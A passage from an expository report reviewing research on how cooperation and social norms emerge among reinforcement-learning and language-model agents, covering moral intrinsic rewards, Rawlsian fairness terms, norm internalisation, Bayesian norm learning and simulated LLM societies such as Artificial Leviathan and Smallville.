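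Cooperation reached about 70 per cent when the majority was utilitarian or kind, and about 60 per cent when it was duty-based. It was lower still with an equality-minded majority, whose members again accepted mutual defection.

The duty-based agents earned the lowest game payoffs because they learned to choose defectors as partners. Their only penalty is for defecting against someone who cooperated last time. Since all agents make some moves at random, even a well-trained duty-based agent occasionally defects by accident. This breaks the norm and brings −5 if its partner is a cooperator, but not if its partner is a known defector, so defectors are the safest partners. The duty-based agents therefore preferred the antisocial types, cooperated with them and were repeatedly exploited. The antisocial agents did especially well in this population.

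The norm of not defecting against a cooperator is reasonable, and nearly all of the duty-based agents' moves complied with it. But it did not cover the choice of partner, and the agents had no other motive to avoid losing points. Tennant and colleagues conclude that narrow norms can lead to "self-sabotaging behavior". If the reward had also included the agents' own payoff, they would have had a reason to avoid exploiters.

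Selfish agents mostly defected in all nine populations, but they cooperated in nearly 40 per cent of games when most agents wanted equality. When most agents were utilitarian, the selfish agents' cooperation fell to 10 per cent in the second half of training. This fits the results for pairs. Utilitarian agents keep cooperating with a partner that defects, so a selfish partner gains by defecting, whereas equality agents tend to match what their partner does. Agents that are harder to exploit may therefore restrain selfish ones more, even though they cooperate less themselves.

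### The same rewards in a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used these rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model. The model reads a description of the game with its payoffs and the previous moves, and answers with one of two neutral labels, "action1" or "action2". Any other answer brings a penalty. The prompt never mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model cannot simply repeat what it has read about the game.

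The team trained the model with four rewards: the game payoff, the duty-based penalty, the utilitarian sum, and the game payoff combined with the duty-based penalty. Under the combined reward, defecting against a player who cooperates twice in a row earns 4 − ξ, where ξ is the penalty, and cooperating earns 3. Cooperation is therefore better in that round if ξ is above 1. Defecting against a player who defected last time carries no penalty, so it still earns more than cooperating. Unlike the pure moral rewards, the combined reward gives the model an incentive both to cooperate and to defend itself.

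Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned strategies in line with the moral rewards. Further training with a moral reward could undo a selfish strategy the model had already learned, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games with two players and two actions. The carry-over matters because such a reward needs a payoff table, which most situations do not have. But these other games also have payoff tables and closely resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, so success in them is only weak evidence about how the model would behave in an ordinary conversation.

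The model's main opponent was also fairly easy to cooperate with. It played tit-for-tat, which is the retaliator's strategy with a cooperative first move. Patient selfish players cooperate with retaliators too, so cooperating with this opponent does not by itself show whether the model's motive is moral or selfish. The team also trained the model against a second learning model, which is a harder test.

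### Fairness to the worst off

A utilitarian agent counts everyone's points equally, so it accepts a loss to one agent if others gain more. Among three agents, it prefers incomes of 10, 10 and 1 to 6, 6 and 6, because the total is 21 instead of 18. The philosopher John Rawls argued that an unequal distribution should give priority to those who have least. The corresponding maximin rule ranks distributions by their smallest share, so it prefers 6, 6 and 6.

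Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built this rule into agents that they call RAWL·E. After each action, an agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after, and adds a term F to its reward:

- F = +ξ if the lowest well-being has risen
- F = 0 if it has stayed the same
- F = −ξ if it has fallen

Well-being is an estimate of how long an agent can survive on its health and the berries it carries. In the experiments ξ was 0.4, and agents also received −0.4 for passing up an action that would have helped the worst-off agent. Woodgate and colleagues call F a "self-directed sanction" and compare it to happiness or guilt. This report calls it an intrinsic reward because nobody else imposes it.

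Four agents forage on a grid, and each dies if its health runs out. In the first scenario, every agent has its own allotment, and some allotments produce more berries than others. In the second, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees, and short agents can reach only those on the ground. Agents can eat a berry or throw it to another agent.

The comparison agents, ordinary deep Q-learners, received 1 point for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. RAWL·E agents received 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, before the fairness term was applied. Their reward for eating was lower so that the fairness term would not simply give them more reward overall. A well-fed RAWL·E agent with a starving neighbour received 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for throwing the neighbour a berry and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for eating the berry itself.

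These are the results for the allotments, averaged over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps:

| | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini coefficient) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Inequality of berries eaten (Gini coefficient) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
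| Steps until the episode ended | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The large effects are on inequality and on the well-being of the worst-off agent, which the extra reward targets. The higher total well-being is more interesting, since the extra reward is not based on the total. The differences in berries eaten, both by the worst-off agent and by the group, were not statistically significant. Woodgate and colleagues also describe RAWL·E societies as more robust because they survived longer, but the gain is less than one step in 50 and they class the effect as negligible.

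The allotments also show how selfish learners can arrive at a norm that exploits some members. An agent with a rich plot learns only from its own reward, and every berry it gives away is one it cannot eat. Its neighbour on a poor plot goes hungry but cannot retaliate, so the rich agent never suffers a loss that could teach it to share. If most agents benefit from keeping everything, the habit becomes standard, and newcomers that learn by watching others adopt it too. Woodgate and colleagues object to learning norms this way because a practice can be common without being right.

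Their experiment does not test this account directly, because the ordinary learners also got a reward for throwing berries and so were not purely selfish. Better evidence comes from the populations of Smit and Santos, where cooperation often benefited only the majority group. Like Tzeng and colleagues, Woodgate and colleagues count a behaviour as a norm once about 90 per cent of agents adopt it, so some of their norms may only be shared habits. One norm they found among RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry when the agent was in good health, had berries to spare and had a neighbour who was doing badly.

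### Rewards learned from judgements of whole episodes

The motives described so far are all hand-written formulas, but it is often easier to say which of two societies is doing better than to say what each member should do at each moment. Caftory and colleagues based their method, MARP, on such comparisons. It adapts a technique that developers use to train chatbots on people's preferences between answers.

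The agents play Harvest, and the method repeats these steps:

1. A formula scores each finished episode by a social goal, such as the group's total harvest. The program stores the episode.
2. The program takes pairs of stored episodes and records which of each pair scored higher.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give a number to every combination of observation and action, so that the numbers add up to more in the better episode.
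4. Each agent learns from these numbers in place of the points for its apples.

If the numbers add up to A in one episode and B in the other, the reward model's estimate of the probability that the first is better is

P = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

For example, if A is 1 higher than B, P is 73 per cent. When the model gets a comparison wrong, training shifts its numbers towards the correct answer. Episodes in which agents eat the last apples of a patch tend to score badly, so the reward for eating a lone apple gradually falls.

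Caftory and colleagues tried two versions of the reward model. The first compares the combined records of all agents. The second compares the records of individual agents, each labelled with the verdict for the whole episode. A greedy agent in a careful group therefore gets the same good label as the others, which makes the training signal noisier.

The agents stopped overharvesting with either version, whereas selfish agents trained with the same algorithm (PPO) never recovered from the collapse. The reward model in the first version clearly gave less for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with four. The reward model in the second did not, so those agents must have learned restraint from something else in the reward.

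Agents trained only for a large harvest did not necessarily share it, and under the second version equality declined steadily. When the judge scored episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality, both versions kept equality high without reducing the harvest. Sustainability and peace also worked as goals when the team combined them with efficiency.

Part of the improvement may come from stored episodes rather than social goals. Caftory and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from these episodes, including some from before the collapse, while the selfish PPO agents had none. A fairer comparison would give the selfish agents stored episodes too.

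The judge in these experiments was a perfectly consistent formula, whereas human judges would disagree with each other and change their minds. The team tested only Harvest, with five runs per goal, and presents the method as a proof of concept.

### Norm terms for a pedestrian and a car

Designers can also take the norm from human behaviour. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in a computer game in which 96 people took turns as a pedestrian or a driver at a crossing. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they speed up or slow down. The first to cross gets another 50. If they collide, the driver ends up with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

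By comparing smooth encounters with awkward ones and collisions, Yang and colleagues identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** It should soon be clear who will go first. The measure is the entropy h = −Σ p × log₂ p, taken over the probabilities that the pedestrian crosses first, that the car does, or that they collide. If all three are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, it is 0.57.
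- **Value alignment.** One player should press ahead while the other gives way. An angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic) describes how much each player's driving or walking favours the other. In smooth encounters, the two angles soon add up to about 90°.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed should usually go first.

The team then trained reinforcement learners on the game. Those whose reward included the three principles as extra terms coordinated well, while those rewarded only with the game's own points still performed poorly. The paper's main text gives no figures for this comparison. Its headline result is a total score 43 per cent above that of two humans playing together. That score came from a different kind of agent, a small model that imitates a language model prompted with the principles.

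Learners fail even though their own points already punish collisions heavily. The crossing resembles the game of chicken, and two cautious players can hold each other up as easily as two bold ones can crash. The starting positions can serve the same purpose as the traffic light in Puelma Touzel's model, because both players can see them and draw the same conclusion about who should go. Tests with copies of the same language-model-based agent fit this view, since without advantage awareness the copies had no way to take different roles and scored lower. The second principle does not require altruism from everyone, since two players who both insist on giving way also violate it.

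### Do these models assume what they set out to explain?

Building values into the reward can be criticised as circular. If a designer rewards an agent for being nice, its niceness is no surprise, and the simulation explains nothing about how cooperation arises among the self-interested. This objection is fair to the kindness agent, whose reward is 5 points for the action labelled "cooperate". It also applies to an even simpler design, in which every agent receives the whole group's reward. Hughes and colleagues reject that design for their own purposes because it "assumes away the problem" of how altruism emerges in individuals. The design also works badly in large groups, because an agent that does nothing is still rewarded for what the others achieve, and so has trouble learning what its own actions contribute.

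They reply that inequity aversion is a motive of individuals, for which there is independent evidence. In laboratory experiments where people can divide money with an anonymous stranger, most give away between 10 and 50 per cent although they have nothing to gain. The open question is what such people do as a group when they have to discover for themselves how to cooperate. The formula does not mention rivers or apples, and one could not have predicted from it that guilt would lead two agents out of five to clean the river but do little for the apples in Harvest, or that a single envious agent could police a whole group.

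The moral agents' failures support this reply. Agents rewarded for equality defected together, and agents with a duty towards cooperators looked for defectors to play with. Neither would have happened if the designers had simply written the result into the reward. The less directly a reward specifies the cooperative action, the more the simulation can explain. By that measure, inequity aversion and maximin explain more than the kindness reward. The learned reward of Caftory and colleagues explains how to produce a given outcome, but not why any society would aim at it.

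The objection matters less to an engineer, who wants agents to cooperate and can design their reward for that purpose. But the engineer cannot choose the reward of agents that other people have built, and most of the moral agents in these simulations did badly against selfish ones.

That weakness also leaves the origin of these motives unexplained. In the mixed populations, the moral types generally earned less from the game than the selfish and antisocial ones. If agents reproduced according to their payoffs, as they do in Axelrod's model, such motives would tend to die out unless the agents that had them benefited in some other way. Hughes and colleagues propose letting the intrinsic rewards evolve, and leave open whether inequity aversion would emerge.

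## How an enforced norm becomes an agent's own motive

A designer who writes guilt or a duty into an agent's reward decides in advance what the agent will care about. People pick up most of their norms from their society, and some of these norms become people's own motives. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, describe internalisation as a mental process that starts from a social norm and produces a new goal, which the agent pursues for its own sake. A value acquired this way depends on experience, so the same agent might have acquired a different value, or none, in another society.

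### Does compliance survive without sanctions?

A researcher can test whether an agent has internalised a norm by stopping the sanctions and seeing whether it still complies. The result is easy to misread, though, because agents can keep complying for other reasons.

One reason an agent may keep obeying a norm after enforcement ends is that unlearning takes time. Suppose a Q-learner plays single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against partners that always cooperate, earning 3 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects. It is fined 4 whenever it defects, so it learns to value cooperating at 3 and defecting at 0. When the fines stop, defecting is worth 4 again, but the agent can discover this only by defecting. With a learning rate of 0.1, each defection moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 4, and the estimate passes 3 after 14 defections. If the agent acts at random on one step in ten,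 it defects by accident about once in 20 steps. Apart from these accidents, it therefore keeps cooperating for about 280 steps without any motive to obey the norm.

An agent may also discover that complying with a norm benefits it. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who quits because of a norm and notices after a few days that food tastes better. They count this as one route to internalisation, but someone who abstains in order to enjoy food is acting out of self-interest. In the experiments of Köster and colleagues, avoiding the poisonous berries is also in an agent's own interest.

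A convincing test therefore needs a forbidden act that is still tempting. The agent must still be able to learn, and the test must last longer than an ordinary learner would take to detect that the sanctions have stopped.

### When an agent stops calculating

Andrighetto and colleagues designed an agent, EMIL-I-A, that can internalise a norm and later abandon it. At first the agent knows that the norm exists but complies only to avoid punishment. It estimates the risk of punishment from what it experiences and observes, and breaks the norm if the estimate is 30 per cent or less. This threshold is close to the best one for a self-interested agent. Punishment takes 4 points from a violator, so with the payoffs above it deters such an agent once the risk exceeds 25 per cent.

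Meanwhile the agent keeps track of the norm's salience, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how active and important the norm seems to be in the group. Various cues raise or lower it:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| The agent itself cooperates | +0.99 |
| The agent itself defects | −0.99 |
| Another agent cooperates | +0.33 |
| Another agent defects and nobody punishes it | −0.66 |
| The agent sees or receives a punishment without a message | +0.33 |
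| The agent sees or receives a punishment with a message about the norm | +0.99 |
| The agent sees or receives a message that teaches the norm | +0.99 |

Punishments and messages count only if they come from agents that cooperated themselves. The program adds up the weighted cues, rescales the sum and uses it to adjust the norm's salience. The team adapted the weights from psychological research on littering. Cues that suggest a normative motive get more weight than cues that could reflect self-interest.

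With these weights, one unpunished defector cancels out two cooperators. Suppose an agent cooperates and observes 99 others, with no punishments or messages. The cues favour the norm if fewer than 34 of the others defect, and count against it if more than 34 do.

The agent internalises the norm once the norm's salience is above a threshold and the agent has weighed the costs and benefits a certain number of times, always with the same result. It then complies without calculating, much as an experienced driver stops at a red light without considering the fine. But it continues to update the norm's salience, and starts calculating again if the salience falls far enough.

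Following a norm without calculating differs from following it for an intrinsic reward. An agent with an internal penalty of 1.5 for defecting still compares its options, so it would defect against a cooperator if the payoff for doing so rose from 4 to 5. An agent that has stopped calculating would not notice the larger payoff. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish between acting from a sense of duty and acting from habit, but their simulation is closer to habit.

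### Withdrawing the punishment

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the design in populations of 100 agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Ten of the agents were educators, which held the norm of cooperation from the start and sent messages about it. The rest were internalisers and ordinary Q-learners in varying proportions. After each game, a player could give up 1 point to take 4 from an opponent that had defected. The internalisers ignored this loss when deciding whether to punish, which removes second-order free-riding by assumption.

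In one experiment, agents could punish only until step 600, which was about how long the internalisers needed to internalise the norm. Cooperation remained stable in populations with many internalisers. In populations with few, the internalisers soon went back to calculating, and cooperation was less stable. The pattern was similar when the chance of punishment declined gradually. Other agents knew the norm but could not internalise it. For them, defection was the dominant strategy once the perceived risk of punishment fell below 30 per cent.

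Internalisers therefore pass the test, but only while enough others comply. Once nobody can punish, every defection counts against the norm. If all the Q-learners defected and the educators sent no messages, the norm would lose salience in any population with more than 34 Q-learners. The educators' messages raise this limit somewhat.

Some of the difference between populations arose because each additional internaliser replaced a Q-learner, which left fewer agents inclined to defect. The time internalisers took to start calculating again also increased with their number, and this is better evidence because it measures how long the habit itself lasted.

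Populations with more internalisers also punished less, which saved points for both punishers and their targets. But Andrighetto and colleagues do not recommend a population of only internalisers. If a norm becomes outdated, some agent has to break it before its salience can fall, and agents that comply automatically will not break it.

The same cues can also be one input to an agent's calculation without replacing it. *Can Lawlike Rules Emerge without the Intervention of Legislators?* (Troitzsch, 2018) uses them in a simulated society where agents can steal, beg, give alms and punish thieves. Each agent weighs a normative drive, based on salience, against an individual drive that depends on its wealth, so the poorest agents are the most inclined to steal. The two competing norms are "Thou shalt not steal!" and "Property is theft!".

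Agents more or less tolerated theft for a long time, and then the norm against it quickly gained salience. Averaged over 96 runs, its final salience was 0.64, compared with 0.27 for the opposing norm. It was slightly higher when 24 neighbours could observe each event (0.66) than when 3 could (0.62). Here a salient norm works more like an intrinsic reward, because a strong enough individual drive can still outweigh it. Enforcement is also easier to explain than in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, because a victim that punishes a thief receives the fine.

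### Anger and guilt in a queue

Emotions could also help turn an external norm into an agent's own motive, if the agent feels guilty after breaking the norm. *Noe* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2021) simulated this with 400 agents that move between their homes and a grocery store. Each agent loses 1 point of health per step, can restore its health by eating, and dies when it has none left. The store serves eight customers per step while the others wait outside, and the only norm is to queue.

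Four societies differ in how their agents treat this norm:

- In the obedient society, agents always queue.
- In the anarchy society, agents jump the queue whenever they cannot get food.
- In the sanctioning society, agents decide on the basis of their earlier experience of complying and violating, and directly sanction each other's behaviour.
- In the Noe society, agents also consider their own emotions, the emotions of those around them and the likely consequences of complying or violating. Witnesses respond to queue-jumping with negative emotions such as anger, and the violator feels shame or guilt.

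Obedience, anarchy and sanctioning are the baselines for judging the Noe society. The results are averages over ten runs of 3,000 steps:

| | Obedient | Anarchy | Sanctioning | Noe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the norm | Always | 22% | 88% | 99% |
| Deaths among 400 agents | 55.3 | 81.6 | 169.3 | 54.0 |
| Average health | 79.3 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 79.0 |
| Average wait in the queue (steps) | 8.95 | 5.45 | 2.55 | 8.95 |

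The Noe agents enforced the norm after about 100 steps, compared with about 1,500 in the sanctioning society. They also waited more than three times as long for food. Tzeng and colleagues had expected emotions to improve the agents' experience of queueing, but the Noe agents waited as long as those in the obedient society.

The survivors in the sanctioning society had short waits and better health because 42 per cent of its agents had died, leaving fewer competitors for food. More than twice as many agents died there as under anarchy. Tzeng and colleagues explain that agents that were slow to learn the norm took advantage of those that had learned it faster, and that some agents died while waiting their turn. A norm can thus be worse than no norm when only some agents follow it. The norm-followers in the foraging model of Castelfranchi and colleagues suffered similarly when they lived among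 cheaters.

The society with emotions had 1.3 fewer deaths among 400 agents than the obedient society, a statistically significant but very small difference. The Noe society's achievement was to reach almost the same result as forced obedience with agents that were free to jump the queue.

It is less clear that emotions caused the difference. Noe agents also consider the consequences of their actions, including death, while the sanctioning agents do not. The study has no society with this foresight but without emotions, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

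The agents also learn only in a limited sense. They take past experience into account and pick the action with the highest expected utility, but the paper gives no rule for how experience changes their estimates. The 100 and 1,500 steps therefore cannot be compared with the training times of reinforcement learners. The agents' guilt is built in. They receive an intrinsic reward of −1 for a violation and +1 for compliance, and they lose 500 points for dying. Tzeng and colleagues never stopped the sanctions, so the study does not test whether guilt alone would sustain the norm.

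### Inferring a norm from what others do

An agent can acquire a norm without being punished or seeing anyone else punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan (2024) give their agents a list of possible norms and let them infer which ones hold. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests but mostly follow a shared set of norms. If another agent passes up something it would normally want, this is evidence of a norm against taking it.

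The agent updates its belief in each norm by Bayes' rule:

new belief ∝ (probability of the observed action if the norm holds) × (old belief)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent does the same calculation for the case where the norm does not hold, then scales the two results so that they add up to 1. It gets the probabilities by working out what a planner with the others' interests would do in each case.

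Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a norm forbids picking apples in a certain orchard. It estimates that an agent walking past would leave the apples alone with a probability of 90 per cent if the norm holds and 30 per cent if it does not. After it has seen one agent leave them, its belief is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.136

or about 14 per cent. Each further observation of this kind triples the odds in favour of the norm.

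| What the newcomer has seen | Belief that the norm holds |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One agent leave the apples | 14% |
| Two | 32% |
| Three | 59% |
| Four | 81% |
| Five | 93% |
| Six | 97% |
| Six leave the apples and a seventh take one | 85% |

A belief does not by itself give the newcomer a reason to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add a violation cost C, which the agent feels whenever it breaks a norm, in proportion to its belief that the norm exists:

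reward = extrinsic reward − belief × C

If an apple is worth 1 point and C is 2, picking one yields 1 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.36 points after two observations, so the newcomer picks it. After three observations it would yield −0.17, so the newcomer leaves it. The agents in the experiments use shortcuts instead of this exact calculation. Some follow a norm once their belief in it passes a threshold. Others choose norms at random, in proportion to their beliefs, and follow them for ten steps before choosing again.

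The first experiment put one Bayesian learner among three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as cleaning a polluted river or paying the cleaner in apples. The learner had 68 possible norms to choose from and acquired most of the five within 300 steps. Agents that learn norms by trial and error from rewards and sanctions need millions of steps, but the Bayesian learner has a head start because it begins with a list of candidate norms and a reasonably accurate model of its world.

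The learner also came to believe in many norms that nobody held. By the end of an episode it had found 83 per cent of the real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were real. It would typically have believed in about 13 norms, four of them real. For example, it sometimes wrongly inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. The others had never moved under those conditions because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty.

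To see whether norms outlast the agents that hold them, the team replaced each agent at the end of its life with a newcomer that had almost no belief in any norm. The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could learn it by watching all the others. The agents eventually forgot the obligations, even when they lived for 600 steps, because obligations applied only to particular roles and newcomers had few examples to learn from. Agents that picked new norms every ten steps also tended to abandon an obligation before fulfilling it, which gave others even less to observe.

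### Useless norms that nobody enforces

In another experiment, three learners started with no established norms. Over 300 steps they agreed on a set of norms, but many of these were useless. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this was probably because of the violation cost.

In the orchard example, this could happen if three agents leave the apples alone for a while because they are busy elsewhere. Each treats the others' behaviour as evidence of a norm against picking them. Once each is more than 50 per cent confident that the norm exists, picking an apple feels worse than leaving it, so all three now avoid the orchard on purpose. This gives each of them more evidence. Since nobody picks an apple, nothing corrects the mistake, and all three lose food by following a norm that none of them wanted.

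With a violation cost below 1, the agents would pick the apples even if they were certain that the norm existed, and other agents would see them do it. But a cost that low would also fail to protect an orchard that needs to recover. The cost depends on the agent's belief that the norm exists, not on whether the norm is useful, so it can preserve harmful norms as well as useful ones. A high enough cost could keep even starving agents away from the apples.

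In the experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues, where agents had a motive to punish with the group, punishment could keep a poor norm in place. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work, the agents' own reluctance to break a norm is enough. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had no comparison group without the violation cost. They rely on earlier literature for the claim that such costs can stabilise harmful norms. They expect agents to arrive at more beneficial norms if the agents are more strategic about which norms they follow.

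### Why a capacity to internalise would evolve

The agents in these models learn the content of their norms from experience, but their designers gave them the capacity to internalise those norms. This capacity needs an evolutionary explanation, as do the moral rewards that designers write in, because selfish rivals would tend to earn more.

The economist Herbert Gintis argues that the capacity to internalise norms benefits individuals in a changing environment. Andrighetto and colleagues summarise his argument as follows: early human societies became more complex faster than genes could adapt people's goals to them, and people who could take on new goals from their society adapted much sooner.

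In *The hitchhiker's guide to altruism* (2003), Gintis explains how internalising norms could also lead to altruism. If most of the norms that people internalise benefit them, a few that harm them can spread along with the rest. Suppose a society teaches ten norms. Nine, such as rules of hygiene, each benefit the person who follows them by 1 point, and the tenth requires that person to sacrifice 5 points for the group. Someone who internalises all ten ends up 4 points ahead of someone who internalises none.

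A rival who internalised only the nine beneficial norms would do even better, gaining 9 points. Gintis's explanation therefore works only if people cannot easily tell which norms benefit them. This is plausible when the benefits come late or are hard to trace, as with the taboo on poisonous berries, but less plausible when a norm demands an obvious sacrifice.

In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson directly model how the capacity to internalise norms evolves. Individuals decide whether to take part in collective actions and whether to punish free riders. They try to maximise a utility that includes both material payoffs and normative values. At first they give the normative values no weight, but this weight can evolve. This resembles a population in which the size of the intrinsic reward m_i is inherited.

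The capacity to internalise norms evolved under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily if groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective, probably because people who only contribute leave free riders better off than themselves, while people who also punish reduce that advantage. Where punishment is common, a selfish individual has to comply most of the time anyway, so someone who complies out of conviction gives up little. Punishing still puts the punisher at a disadvantage, but free riders who expect punishment are likely to contribute, which leaves fewer of them to punish.

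Most individuals in these models ended up with an intermediate degree of internalisation. A few were willing to make extreme sacrifices for their group, and a few were completely unaffected by norms. An individual with a moderate motive would follow a norm when doing so means a small material loss and break it when the loss is large, so a population that has evolved to internalise norms would still need some enforcement when compliance means a large loss.

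## Norms in populations of language-model agents

The agents described so far begin with no norms or only those their designers gave them, whereas an agent built on a large language model begins with many norms learned from human writing. The enormous amount of text used to train these models is full of etiquette, arguments about fairness and accounts of overfishing. A population of such agents may therefore be orderly without having developed any norms together.

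### What "self-interested" means for a language model

In a typical simulation, a program sends the model a prompt that describes the world, the agent's character, recent events and the available actions. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. The model does not change, so the agent adapts only through changes in the prompt. If the program deletes the agent's memory, the agent returns to its initial behaviour.

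A Q-learner is self-interested because it learns from its own rewards, each of which changes its estimates. A language-model agent may see the same rewards in its prompt, but they do not train it. If the prompt describes it as selfish, it behaves as the model has learned to portray selfish people. Fine-tuning on game payoffs or moral rewards, as Tennant and colleagues did, is an exception because it changes the model.

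This makes a state of nature hard to create. A designer can set a Q-learner's intrinsic reward to zero but can't remove the norms that a language model has absorbed from its training text. Even if a researcher removes the enforcement and tells the agents to be selfish, some reluctance to steal or overfish may remain.

Showing that a norm emerged is also harder with language-model agents. If they stop overfishing, they may have learned to do so from each other, followed a hint in the prompt or drawn on text about shared fisheries in their training data. Q-learners that stop overfishing must have learned to do so in the simulation, because they start it untrained.

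### From robbery to a sovereign

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated Hobbes's account in *Artificial Leviathan*, using nine agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or donate. It remembered the last 30 events it was involved in.

The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

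P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

so an agent that is stronger by 1 point wins 73 per cent of the time. If the victim concedes, it enters a permanent contract. The robber may take its food or land at will from then on, and in return should protect it against other robbers.

In all four runs with the standard settings, all the other agents eventually conceded to a single agent. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, more than 60 per cent of early actions were robberies, and a single sovereign ruled from day 21. Robbery then declined, while farming and trade increased. No agent donated anything in any run.

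The prompt already contained much of this story. It gave the agents Hobbes's causes of quarrel by stating that they were self-centred, had reason to distrust strangers and valued glory more than survival, although they otherwise wished to live in peace. It also instructed any agent with less than 1 unit of food to rob someone, and stated that a superior would punish agents who cheated in a trade. Like the reinforcement learners that voted for a sovereign, these agents chose an institution that their designers had already defined.

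Scarcity explains little of the violence, because the agents could have lived by farming. The food an agent grows in a day equals its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. With 10 units of land, it grows 5 units of food on average, five times what it eats. The prompt gave the agents other reasons to rob.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the result held under other settings. Populations of 5 or 15 agents behaved much like those of 9, and changing the numbers for aggressiveness and greed in the prompts made little difference. Memory mattered more, and agents that remembered only one day took more than 90 days on average to accept a common ruler. This fits the idea that agents concede because they remember repeated defeats.

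The peaceful ending also depended on some randomness in the agents' answers, which casts more doubt on the result. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting can restrict them to the most probable ones. With a strict limit, the agents did nothing but rob and resist, and such limits generally delayed or prevented the rise of a common ruler. Dai and colleagues suggest that farming and trade may be unattractive to rational agents in this world, or that peace would have taken longer.

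The evidence that the agents adapted to experience is clearer. After a victim resisted, the robber waited longer before its next robbery than after a victim conceded, a statistically significant difference. The prompt and the rules still largely determined the course of events. GPT-3.5's training text probably also included Hobbes's argument, and the experiment cannot separate that influence from the others.

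### A town where people stop smoking indoors

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied milder conflicts in Smallville, a simulated town where language-model agents plan their days, move about and talk. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 spent two simulated days around a café. Some liked to smoke in public, speak loudly or tip, and others had the opposite preferences.

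Three of the ten were "norm entrepreneurs", which held norms from the start and tried to persuade others. All three opposed smoking indoors and favoured quiet in public places, and two supported tipping. A norm spreads from them in several steps:

1. An agent sees behaviour that conflicts with one of its norms and decides whether to speak to the offender.
2. The other agent goes over the conversation and writes down any norm it finds there, with a score from 1 to 100 for importance. It can also infer norms from what it observes.
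3. It checks that the norm matches the conversation, is not a duplicate, is of the right type and does not conflict with a norm it already holds.
4. If the norm passes, the program includes it in the prompts for the agent's future plans and actions.

In each of five runs, all ten agents accepted and followed norms of not smoking indoors and being quiet by the end of the second day. A tipping norm also emerged every time, but more slowly, perhaps because failing to tip caused less serious conflict. Conflicts rose sharply when the agents first met and had almost disappeared by the end.

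One agent, Carlos, was a habitual smoker. When another customer told him about the harm of smoking, he put out his cigarette, but he lit another 12 minutes later. After a norm entrepreneur also objected, he recorded the norm, and the next day he followed it and reminded someone else to do the same. No one had fined or excluded him. Reprimands are enough in this town because the agents are designed to turn what they hear into instructions to themselves.

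The design also favours whichever norm an agent hears first. Ordinary agents begin with an empty list of norms, so the first norm they hear about smoking conflicts with nothing, and once accepted it blocks an opposing one. Carlos's fondness for smoking was in his character description, not his list of norms, so the check for conflicting norms did not cover it. The town began with five agents for tipping and five against, but two of the three that campaigned were for it. The advantage of being heard first may therefore help to explain why tipping always won.

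Ren and colleagues acknowledge that language models may already contain social norms, and a ban on smoking in cafés is among the most familiar. The simulated town shows that conversation can spread a norm from three agents to ten and change what they do. It provides weaker evidence about where norms come from, since the entrepreneurs' descriptions contained the main ones. A few norms, such as keeping the environment healthy, appeared without being in any description. These are the best candidates for new norms, but they too are common in human writing.

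### Altruistic and selfish villagers at a lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* that a model that knows how its actions affect its payoff may simply retrieve a strategy from its training. To make such recall less useful, they do not tell their agents, villagers who fish in a shared lake, how effort turns into fish or how the stock recovers. The agents have to infer this from everyone's effort and accumulated payoff.

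The lake holds at most 300 fish, and the stock regrows as in Cheang's model, fastest when the lake is half full. In the harsh environment the growth rate is 0.2 (Cheang used 0.3), so the lake can produce at most 15 fish per round, or 1.5 for each of ten villagers. In the rich environment the rate is 0.6, which allows 45 fish, or 4.5 each. Every villager has to eat a fixed amount per round. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so a village can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

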